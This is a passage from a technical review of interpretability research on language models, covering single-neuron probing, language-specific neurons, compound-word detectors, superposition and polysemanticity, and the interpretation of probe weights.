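The token-by-token check is good evidence that the neuron is active on French in general. The same claim is weaker for code, because many of the code neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found don't activate inside comments. A comment in a Go file is usually English prose, so the neuron may be more accurate than the label, which covers the whole file. But then the feature is something like "Go syntax", which the dataset doesn't label.

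The neuron also fires in non-French text on French names and other words closely associated with France, so the claim that it is inactive outside French is not strictly true. It may track how likely the text is to be French, since a French name is evidence for that, or it may respond to France as a topic. A German article about French wine that contained no French words or names would help to separate these explanations. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that neurons for a culture are largely separable from neurons for its language, with some overlap, which suggests that the distinction is worth testing.

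Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted rather than polysemantic if it responds to several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. French prose and French surnames look like facets of one concept. But the boundary is subjective, so two researchers could agree on everything that activates a neuron and still disagree about whether it is monosemantic.

Ruling out rare features is harder still. Suppose the neuron also responds to something that makes up one token in 100 million. A random sample of 14 million tokens, the size of the parliamentary dataset, would have only a 13% chance of containing even one case. Parliamentary debates also aren't a random sample, and they contain practically no chess notation or DNA sequences. Even if a few cases did appear, they would be too few to see in a histogram of millions of activations. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking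 by hand at the neuron's strongest activations in collections where little French should appear. They conclude that current methods can't prove monosemanticity, although they think these neurons probably are monosemantic.

Summary statistics can hide common exceptions as well as rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet these titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section titles. The F1 score can still be high because section titles are a tiny share of the text outside paper titles. For example, a neuron might fire on all 1,000 paper-title tokens in a collection and on 1,200 section-title tokens among a million others. A test set with all the paper-title tokens and 3,000 random others would include only about four of those section-title tokens, so the neuron's precision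 would be 99.6%, compared with 45% in the full collection.

### Choosing the negative examples

Whether "French" is the best description depends on which alternatives the dataset rules out. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a neuron that represents politicians, in which the positive examples are politicians' names. The model might also have a neuron for anything political, including the phrase "Democratic Party", and another for people in general. The table shows which of these neurons would score well with different negative examples.

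| Negative examples | Politician neuron | Politics neuron | Person neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of other people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names of other people and political text without names | Yes | No | No |

Random tokens make poor negatives because few of them concern politics or people. The best negatives are closely related to the feature, but choosing them requires some idea of what else the neuron might detect. For verb tense, Gurnee and colleagues used only other verbs as negatives. For the numerators of fractions, half of the negatives were denominators and the rest were random tokens. To find neurons for a person's gender, they used activations on the surname only, because first names often reveal gender.

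The French probe has the same limitation. It compared French with eight other European languages, so it couldn't distinguish a neuron for French from one that also responds to Catalan. The positive examples were all parliamentary speech, and the researchers warn that their probes may have picked up style or topic rather than language.

Precision and recall help show when a label is too broad or too narrow. In Pythia 6.9B, a probe for passive verbs found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that modify a noun, like "written" in "the letter written yesterday". A probe for verbs found a neuron with high precision and low recall. It was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or certain participles. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category. But the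 scores also depend on the probe's cutoff. Giving positive examples more weight during training raises recall and lowers precision without changing the neuron, so low precision alone doesn't show that a neuron is broad.

### The illusion in top-activating examples

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a popular shortcut, looking for a common theme in the passages that activate a neuron most, can be misleading. The top sentences for unit 221 of BERT's last layer had a different theme in each dataset. In Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

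The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in groups of ten sentences from four datasets, without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern for 80% of units, compared with 14% of random groups. Units averaged about 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. But the annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions in activation space, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a unit is special.

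Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The ten sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. Some of the patterns were real but limited to particular datasets. For about a quarter of word–unit pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's activation increased within one dataset, but this held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs.

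These units were dimensions of the hidden state, which has no privileged basis, so it isn't surprising that they looked no more meaningful than random directions. MLP neurons can produce a similar illusion. Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the top examples of a compound-word neuron, and 16 of the top 20 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". These examples don't show that the neuron also responds to many unrelated English phrases. Top examples are still useful for finding rare features that a random sample misses, but they need to come from several kinds of text, and researchers also need to sample ordinary activations to see what the neuron usually does.

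### How a German neuron becomes useful

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed a German context neuron through the training of Pythia 70M. At each saved checkpoint, they trained one-neuron probes to distinguish German from English, using 10,000 activations for each language. In total, 229 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point. Most did so around checkpoint 10, when the model was rapidly improving at both languages, but soon stopped distinguishing them this well.

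The best neuron reached an F1 of 0.90 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. To test whether the model used it, Quirke and colleagues fixed it at its average value on English text. This raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, but by over 10% at checkpoint 100. Most of this increase came after the neuron had become an excellent detector. Removing any of the other neurons usually had no noticeable effect, even though some had predicted German very well. A high probe score was therefore a poor guide to how much the model depended on a neuron.

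The German neuron affects the output in two ways. Its output weights directly raise the probability of common German tokens. It also acts through later neurons that continue familiar three-token German sequences, but only when the German neuron is active. To separate these effects, the researchers removed the German neuron while holding everything in later layers at its normal value, which left only the direct effect. They then did the reverse to measure the indirect effect. On sequences chosen because they relied on the neuron, nearly all the damage came from losing the indirect effect, and removing the neuron more than doubled the fully trained model's loss.

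The model could already predict these sequences before it depended on the German neuron, and its predictions hardly improved afterwards. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the connection reduces interference by stopping unrelated text from activating the later neurons. They studied one small model and selected sequences where the neuron mattered, so other context neurons may develop differently. Their probe also compared German with English only, so its F1 of 0.97 doesn't rule out that the neuron also responds to Dutch.

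Larger models may also lose some early information about language. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) trained dense probes to identify a token's language from the hidden states of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. Early in training, the probes were accurate at every layer. By step 400,000, accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and had also fallen in the middle layers, but it remained high in the last layers. Over the same period, the neurons that best predicted a concept such as "house" became more similar across languages.

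### Language-specific neurons since 2024

Most later work looks for groups of neurons. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, used a method close to one-neuron probing. They averaged each unit's activation over a text and ranked units by how well this average identified one of six languages. They kept the top 1,000 units and the bottom 1,000, which tend to be least active on the language. Any two languages shared fewer than 5% of these units.

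Fixing all 2,000 neurons at their typical values for a language strongly affected what the model wrote without a prompt. The average share of texts in the desired language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM-564M and from 15% to 36% in Llama 2 7B. For Spanish in one BLOOM model, setting only the bottom neurons worked far better than setting only the top ones (94% against 44%), so neurons that become inactive in a language can matter as much as those that become active. No single neuron seems to be enough, since Arora and colleagues found many that identified a language perfectly in an antonym task but none that controlled the output language by itself.

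Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a widely used score called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens in each language k on which its activation was positive, scaled these shares to add up to 1, and computed the entropy of the result:

$$\text{LAPE}=-\sum_k \tilde p_k\log \tilde p_k.$$

A neuron that is equally active in seven languages has a LAPE score of log 7 ≈ 1.95. One that is active on 60% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each other language scores about 0.47. If it is also active on 60% of Spanish tokens, it still scores only 0.90. LAPE can therefore count a neuron as specific to several languages at once, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, which is a much weaker property than monosemanticity.

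Tang and colleagues identified about 23,000 language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, but this number follows from their decision to keep the 1% with the lowest scores. Only 836 were for English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. They suggested that English needs fewer neurons because it dominates the training data.

The low count may instead be partly due to counting only positive activations. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared the full distribution of each neuron's activations across languages, including negative values. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the English neurons chosen this way raised the loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47 nats, while removing LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage. Well over half of the newly identified English neurons had a negative average activation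 on English text. These negative neurons were also the ones that worked for switching the output from English to another language, which succeeded in 75% of cases, compared with 1% using LAPE's neurons.

A neuron can be more active in a language without being necessary for it. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) chose neurons by their relevance to the model's output rather than by their activity. Removing them mainly harmed the target language but also had some effect on others. Armstrong and colleagues found that removing the 2% of neurons most specific to code lowered scores on English-language maths problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. These "code neurons" are most active on code, but the model evidently uses them for other tasks too.

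Armstrong and colleagues also found selective neurons for some contexts but not others. Up to 1.14% of a model's neurons had more than 60% of their activity on one of English, Spanish, Chinese or code. When they compared four groups of academic subjects, none of 939,008 neurons across three models passed the same threshold, although a probe could identify the subject with over 85% accuracy. They attribute this to training data, since biology and physics texts share far more vocabulary than English and Chinese texts do, but they didn't test the explanation by training models on different mixtures of text.

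Many "language" neurons may detect writing systems rather than languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted Hindi and other languages into the Latin alphabet and applied LAPE again. The neurons it selected for romanised Hindi were almost entirely different from those for Hindi in its usual script, and barely overlapped with those for English. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the selection much less. The split remained in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate romanised text reasonably well. A neuron for French can't rely on script alone, because French and English share an alphabet, but it could still respond mainly to common French words and spellings rather than to grammar.

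## N-gram detectors, polysemanticity and superposition

Many neurons in a model's early layers respond to n-grams, which are specific sequences of n tokens, whereas context neurons are active across whole passages. A single early-layer neuron often responds to many unrelated n-grams. Gurnee and colleagues believed that these neurons were the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

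### Joining tokens into words and phrases

Tokens often don't match units of meaning. "Social security" is two tokens, although the phrase means something quite different from either word alone. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, also splits some single words. It keeps "Harvard" as one token when the word follows a space but otherwise splits it into "Har" and "vard", and the starting vector for "vard" can't contain much information about universities.

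The model therefore has to combine neighbouring tokens before it can do much else. In a 2022 paper on softmax linear units, Elhage and colleagues suggested that early neurons do much of this combining, which they called detokenization. Attention first copies information about the previous token to the current position. Let x be 1 if the previous token is "social" and y be 1 if the current token is "security", with both 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 for "social security" and 0 for any other combination. In Pythia models this can't happen before the second layer, because each layer's attention and MLP blocks take the same input, so the first MLP receives only the current token.

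A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. Only a tiny fraction of them are meaningful phrases, but these could easily outnumber the 8,192 neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B. If they do, the layer can't have a separate neuron for each phrase.

### The compound-word experiment

Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common pairs of alphabetical tokens in part of the Pile. They kept pairs in which each word predicted the other with a probability below 0.3, since a probe could otherwise do well by recognising one word. From these they chose 21 compounds by hand, including "prime factors", "living room" and "blood pressure".

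The dataset for each compound was designed to contain 2,000 passages that ended with the compound and 8,000 that ended with only one of its words in the right place. For "social security", half of these negatives would end in "social" plus another word, and half in another word plus "security". Each passage was 24 tokens long, and the probe read the activations on the last token. A neuron that detected only a preceding "social" would fail on the first kind of negative, and one that detected only "security" would fail on the second.

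For every compound, many neurons each distinguished the positives from the negatives almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues then recorded these neurons' activations on 300 million tokens of ordinary text and found that they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. One neuron in the second layer of Pythia 70M activated on both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant").

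The probe scores did not show this because every negative example shared a word with the compound. These close negatives were needed to show that the neurons combine both words. But a test set for "social security" contained few unrelated phrases, so a neuron could respond to thousands of other phrases and still score close to 1.

### Three neurons for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues next looked at three neurons in the same layer that all responded to "social security". Each was much less active on phrases that contained only one of the two words. Each also responded to many unrelated inputs, some of which activated it more strongly than "social security" did, so no cutoff on a single neuron could isolate the phrase. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

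Adding helps because the neurons have different false alarms. Here is an example with invented activations:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| "national security" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unrelated phrase P | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Unrelated phrase Q | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Phrase P activates neuron 1 twice as strongly as "social security" does, and phrase Q likewise activates neuron 2 more strongly than "social security" does. A cutoff of 5 on the summed activations still classifies every case correctly.

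Sharing neurons like this makes room for more phrases. A set of 100 neurons can detect 100 phrases if each phrase has its own neuron, but more than 1,600 if each phrase uses three neurons and no two phrases share more than one. Each neuron then responds to about 49 phrases. If every response has a strength of 1, the responses of a phrase's three neurons add up to 3 when that phrase appears and to at most 1 when a different phrase appears.

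"Almost perfectly" may still leave many errors. Because "social security" is rare, false alarms could outnumber correct detections even at a very low false-alarm rate, as with the neuron for paper titles. Gurnee and colleagues also report no experiment that removes the three neurons, so the result shows that a probe can detect the phrase from the sum of their activations, but not whether later layers do the same.

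### Two kinds of interference

The scheme with 100 neurons works only if the phrases don't occur together. Three different phrases could each activate one of the neurons for "social security", and the sum of those neurons would also be 3. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one of two features is present and the model has to determine which. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model has to detect both without confusing them with an unusually strong version of one.

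Suppose features A and B have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.4. Projecting onto A's direction gives 1 if only A is present, 0.4 if only B is, and 1.4 if both are. A ReLU with a bias of −0.4 turns B's 0.4 into 0, which is enough if A and B never occur together. If they can occur together, the output for A still depends on B, because it is 0.6 for A alone and 1 for both. It is much harder for a single ReLU or GELU to give the same output in these two cases while giving zero for B alone.

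Simultaneous interference becomes negligible when features are rare. If A and B each occur independently on 1% of tokens, exactly one of them is present on about 2% of tokens, and both on 0.01%. If each occurs on 0.1% of tokens, the figures are about 0.2% and 0.0001%. As features become rarer, the benefit of representing them and the alternating interference both fall in proportion to their frequency, while simultaneous interference falls with the square of their frequency.

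*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works out the trade-off exactly for the smallest possible case, two yes-or-no features stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are present. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing f₁ perfectly and always guessing 0 for f₂ gives an error of p. With p = 0.01, sharing the number reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

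A linear regression on h can explain only half of the variation in f₁, however rare the features are, because h varies just as much with f₂. A poor linear fit therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing. The classifiers used in sparse probing are less affected by this problem because they apply a cutoff. For example, predicting f₁ whenever h is above 0.5 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1 − p.

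N-grams suit superposition unusually well because those of the same length are mutually exclusive. Only one two-token sequence can end at a given token, so "social security" and "prime factors" never interfere simultaneously. N-grams are also binary, which limits alternating interference, whereas a weak true signal of a graded feature can look the same as a strong false one. But n-grams of different lengths can end at the same token, as "social security" and "the social security" do, and a phrase can occur alongside features of the wider context.

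### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a toy network that arranged its five features as a pentagon only when they were rare. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions.

Gurnee and colleagues give an exact version of the pentagon for mutually exclusive features. Exactly one of the five features is present, with a value of 1. Feature i has a two-dimensional vector w_i, and the five vectors are evenly spaced around a circle of radius α, 72 degrees apart. If feature i is present, the hidden state is w_i and the output for feature j is

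$$x'_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot w_i+b).$$

The output should be 1 for the feature that is present, so α² + b = 1. It should be 0 for that feature's neighbours, and the least negative bias that achieves this satisfies α² cos 72° + b = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\alpha^2=\frac{1}{1-\cos 72^\circ}\approx 1.447,\qquad b=-\alpha^2\cos 72^\circ\approx-0.447.$$

When feature 1 is present, the outputs are as follows.

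| Output | w_j · w₁ | After adding the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.447 | 1 | 1 |
| Features 2 and 5 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 3 and 4 | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

Two numbers are thus enough to recover any of the five features without error. The ReLU alone removes negative interference, and the bias cancels the small positive interference from neighbouring features.

The construction fails if two features occur together. With features 1 and 3 both present, the sum for each of them is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which ReLU turns into 0. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447. The network would output a positive value for feature 2, which is absent, and miss the two features that are present.

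Elhage, Hume and colleagues describe training as a balance between the benefit of representing features and the cost of interference. If all features matter equally, their loss on inputs with a single feature at full strength is proportional to

$$\sum_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot w_i+b_j)^2.$$

The first sum penalises features that the network represents too weakly, and the second penalises interference. Both are zero in the five-feature construction. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats dimensions as a limited resource shared by features that differ in importance. In its toy model, the most important features can each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between may get a fraction. Each feature in the pentagon has two fifths of a dimension.

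### Storing features and computing them

The pentagon is an example of representational superposition, in which a network compresses features it has already computed. Gurnee and colleagues expect this in the residual stream. They use "computational superposition" for a layer that computes more features than it has neurons, as an MLP would have to do to detect a very large number of phrases. The pentagon doesn't show that this is possible, because each of its five outputs has its own ReLU.

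A neural network can store many more features than it can compute, according to results by Adler and Shavit (2024) that Shi, Li and colleagues review. If only a fixed number of yes-or-no features are present at once, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. But if a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision must be able to compute any chosen list of combinations such as "A and B", the limit on the list's length grows slightly more slowly than the square of the width.

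Phrase detection is a task of this kind, and Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a network for it. They connected each ReLU neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gave it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its inputs are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both inputs A and B shows whether both are present, which closely resembles adding up the neurons for "social security". The theoretical guarantee holds only for very wide layers. One of its bounds includes the eighth power of log₂ d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that factor alone is about 25 billion.

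Hänni and colleagues also proved that suitable random networks make all such pairs readable to some accuracy without training. A probe could therefore find "social security" in a layer that never learned the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues compared trained neurons with random directions in the same layer. They didn't report a comparison with an untrained model, which would show how much of the probe's success comes from training.

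Whether training produces computational superposition has been a matter of dispute. Shi, Li and colleagues describe three studies of one toy task, in which 50 neurons must apply ReLU separately to 100 features:

- Braun and colleagues (2025) found that a trained network beat the simple solution of handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the others. They concluded that it computed more features than it had neurons.
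- Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the task's design had accidentally mixed the features together in the target output. Without this mixing, the advantage disappeared.
- Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and penalised the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which makes a few large errors much more costly than many small ones. The network then did share its neurons. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

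In the last study, moving one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons changed the output to the second feature in every pair tested. This is strong evidence that the network encodes features in small groups of polysemantic neurons. The study also shows that this encoding depends on the training objective, since under squared error the network still ignored half of the features. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, which none of the three studies tested.

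### Weights in the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in the weights of Pythia models. The circle construction works for any number of features n if the angle between neighbours is 360°/n. Adding more features requires longer weight vectors and biases that are more negative.

| Features | Squared radius | Bias | Weight norm | Bias × norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
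| 5 | 1.447 | −0.447 | 1.203 | −0.538 |
| 6 | 2.000 | −1.000 | 1.414 | −1.414 |
| 8 | 3.414 | −2.414 | 1.848 | −4.461 |
| 10 | 5.236 | −4.236 | 2.288 | −9.693 |

The paper gives the product in the last column as cos θ/(cos θ − 1), where θ is the angle between neighbours, but this is only the bias. Multiplying by the norm gives

$$b\,\|w\|=-\frac{\cos\theta}{(1-\cos\theta)^{3/2}}.$$

For five features, the product is −0.538 rather than −0.447. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the correct product also falls steadily as n increases.

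Gurnee and colleagues computed this product for every neuron and found unusually large weights and strongly negative biases in the early layers. They concluded that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

But a neuron dedicated to one phrase would have similar weights. The neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) detects exactly one phrase. Its two weights are both 1, so their norm is 1.414. Its bias is −1, so the product of norm and bias is −1.414, the same as for six features in two dimensions. Any neuron that must stay inactive until several conditions hold needs a negative bias, whether or not it also detects other things. The construction also gives each stored feature its own output neuron, so it is at best indirect evidence about features that share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that other causes could produce the same pattern.

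### The case for superposition in real models

The two-neuron example with French and computer code showed that polysemantic neurons and distributed features can exist without superposition. To rule out this simpler explanation, Gurnee and colleagues argue that models have more features than neurons, that features would line up with neurons if there were enough neurons, and that small groups of neurons represent single features.

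Gurnee and colleagues argue that models have many features to represent because internet text contains an enormous variety of phrases and facts. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and can probably recognise more people than that, and most names take several tokens, so the model has to combine tokens to recognise them. This is plausible, but it is an estimate of what a model ought to represent. Gurnee and colleagues say that conclusive proof of superposition requires identifying more features than neurons, but they studied 21 compounds in layers with thousands of neurons.

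*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) comes closer to a count, though not for neurons. In its toy model, loss is inversely proportional to width when superposition is strong. In open-weight language models, the part of the loss that depends on width was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cuts it to about 53%, close to the predicted 50%. As Shi, Li and colleagues note, the study treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined only the output head, which turns the final residual stream into predictions. The vocabulary is much larger than the stream is wide, so the result supports superposition in storage, but the study didn't measure the MLP layers.

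Gurnee and colleagues tested whether neurons are meaningful axes by comparing a layer's 50 best neurons with the 50 best directions in a randomly mixed copy of the layer. To choose each set of 50, they took the 100 coordinates with the largest mean difference for a compound word and trained a separate probe on each coordinate. They used five random mixtures and four early layers of Pythia 1B. The neurons predicted the compound words better than the mixed directions did, which is evidence that the neuron axes matter.

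The argument depends on features getting their own neurons whenever there are enough neurons, which a comparison with random mixtures can't show. Even an untrained layer might pass the same test. Each of its neurons applies GELU to a separate sum, so a few will respond to "social" and "security" together by chance, and mixing in thousands of other neurons would obscure their signal.

The evidence that small groups of neurons represent single features is also mixed. One to five neurons usually stood out for each compound, which fits a sparse code, but all of the top 50 had high F1 scores. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model may use more neurons than a classifier needs, to widen the gap between true and false signals. Accuracy that rises with k is also ambiguous, because a composition of broader features would produce the same curve. Composition is less likely for "social security",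 because its neurons also respond to unrelated phrases.

### Other origins of polysemantic neurons

Researchers had seen polysemantic neurons in image models before anyone had a theory of them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemanticity to work from 2016 and 2017, which described a neuron that responded to two kinds of animal faces and to car bodies. Neuroscientists call a related phenomenon mixed selectivity, and it may have a different purpose. Shi, Li and colleagues cite Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who found that neurons that respond to combinations of task variables make it easier for a linear readout to classify those combinations. This can be useful even when there are plenty of neurons.

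Polysemanticity can also be an accident of training. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, studied toy networks with at least as many hidden units as features. Each feature starts out connected to every unit by small random weights. An L1 penalty on the activations then favours concentrating each feature in one unit, usually the one to which it happened to be most strongly connected. With m units, two features have the same strongest unit with probability 1/m. In half of these cases their weights have opposite signs, so the ReLU at the output removes the interference and training has no reason to separate them. With n features, this predicts about

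$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\times\frac{1}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic units. For 256 features, that is about 64 with 256 units and 4 with 4,096 units, and the experiments roughly agreed.

Each training example in this setup contained only one feature, so features that shared a unit were never active together and didn't interfere. N-grams also occur one at a time, so compound words are a poor test for distinguishing accidental sharing from superposition. However, the mechanism doesn't apply directly to Pythia. The toy network's hidden units are linear and can use positive values for one feature and negative values for another, whereas a GELU neuron's activation can't be strongly negative.

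Noise may also cause polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the hypothesis that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, makes neurons polysemantic by encouraging a network to store features redundantly. Shi, Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

One recent experiment supports the idea that a shortage of neurons is one cause of polysemanticity. Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into more neurons with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of non-zero weights constant. On logic tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, most of all where there had been the most features per neuron. This pattern would be less expected if polysemanticity were purely accidental. The experiment did not involve a large language model.

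Some apparent polysemanticity comes from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that standard measures ignore whether the inputs share a word form. A neuron that detects the word "bank" will respond to text about both rivers and finance, so it may count as polysemantic even though it detects one word. A shared word form can't explain a neuron that responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have no word in common. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that the top 30% of GPT-2's neurons for positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with the top 30% for negative ones, and counted this as high polysemanticity. But both groups are film reviews, so many of the shared neurons may respond to writing about films.

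### Dedicated detectors in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* reached a nearly opposite conclusion about early layers. It examined OPT, Meta's family of models with up to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either exactly zero or active. The researchers looked for neurons that detect specific tokens. A neuron counted as a token detector if it was active at least 95% of the time on a group of one to five tokens and at least 95% of its activations were on that group. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. The tokens in a group were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

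For over 80% of these neurons, the output weights pointed away from the tokens that activated them. The neuron for "school", for example, makes "district" a more likely next token and "school" a less likely one. These neurons appear to remove information about the current token and help predict the next one.

The paper's explanation is that early layers deal with a limited number of simple patterns, so a large model can give many of them dedicated neurons, while later layers deal with far more concepts than they have neurons. Gurnee and colleagues instead place most of the superposition in the early layers. The findings are easier to reconcile than the explanations, because there are far fewer tokens than phrases, and the 5,351 neurons are only about 0.2% of the model's roughly 2.4 million, so many others could still be polysemantic.

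The dead neurons in OPT are harder to reconcile with a shortage of neurons. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated in a sample of over 20 million tokens of varied text. Some may detect patterns too rare to appear in that sample. Others may have got stuck during training, since a ReLU neuron that always outputs zero gets no gradient to change its weights. These would be wasted capacity, and the remaining neurons could still be in short supply.

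No layer of the 66-billion-parameter model had dedicated detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000, and each layer mostly detected tokens that earlier layers had not. A model could spread its phrase detectors across layers in the same way, so a large number of phrases in the whole model doesn't show that any single layer has more features than neurons.

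## What probe weights say about single neurons

A neuron's weight in a trained probe only shows how that probe uses the neuron's activation. The weight can be tiny for a neuron that predicts the feature perfectly, and large for a neuron that carries no information about it. Many rankings still sort neurons by the size of their weights, on the assumption that a neuron with a large weight holds a lot of information about the feature.

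### Scale, penalties and other neurons

Suppose neuron 1's activation is 1 on French text and 0 on everything else, and neuron 2's is always a tenth of neuron 1's. A linear probe that outputs w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ reproduces the French label exactly whenever w₁ + w₂/10 = 1. Without a penalty, training could stop at weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 10, or −4 and 50. A weak L1 penalty gives 1 and 0, because relying on neuron 2 would take a weight ten times as large. A weak L2 penalty gives about 0.99 and 0.10. You couldn't tell from any of these pairs that the two neurons are equally informative.

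Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation removes the difference in scale but not the other problems. The two neurons are now exact copies, so an L2 penalty splits the weight equally between them. With ten copies, each would get only about a tenth of the total, although any one of them predicts the label perfectly. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues cited the sensitivity of weights to correlation, variance and penalties when they selected dimensions by held-out performance instead.

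Weights learned from all the neurons can also be badly wrong for a subset of them. Stańczak and colleagues trained a linear probe on all 768 hidden-state dimensions of multilingual BERT, then set all but a random subset of its inputs to zero. They scored it by normalised mutual information, which estimates the share of the uncertainty about the label that the probe removes. The estimate turns negative if the probe is confidently wrong too often. Across 29 combinations of language and grammatical feature, the average was 0.78 with all the dimensions but −0.06 with a random 100. The 100 dimensions still contained useful information, since one version of the latent-variable probe, which trains on many different subsets, averaged 0.31 on them.

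### Weights that cancel noise

In the toy layer with neurons A, B and C, the perfect probe gives C a weight of −1, even though C carries no information about the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described the same problem in brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Scientists commonly took a large classifier weight at a brain location as a sign that the signal was present there. The paper warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong tissue.

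One of their examples has two measurement channels, which could equally be two neurons. The first channel averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both, yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding twice the second channel to the first cancels much of the noise without changing the difference between the classes. The noise variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42, which raises accuracy from about 93% to 99%. Both weights are positive, so their signs don't show which channel's average differs between the classes either.

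Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter, which is the classifier's list of weights, and an activation pattern, which describes how strongly a signal appears in each channel:

$$x = a\,s+\varepsilon, \qquad \hat s = w\cdot x.$$

In the first equation, the signal s produces the measurements x, with a as its pattern and ε as noise. In the second, the classifier uses the filter w to estimate the signal from the measurements. The filter must both pick up the signal and suppress the noise, so its weights depend on both.

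They also proved that one can convert a filter into the corresponding pattern:

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)},$$

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the measurements. Each entry of the pattern is then proportional to the covariance between one channel and the classifier's output. For the two-channel example,

$$\Sigma_x w=\begin{pmatrix}3.27&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.67\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

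so the pattern correctly shows the signal in the first channel only.

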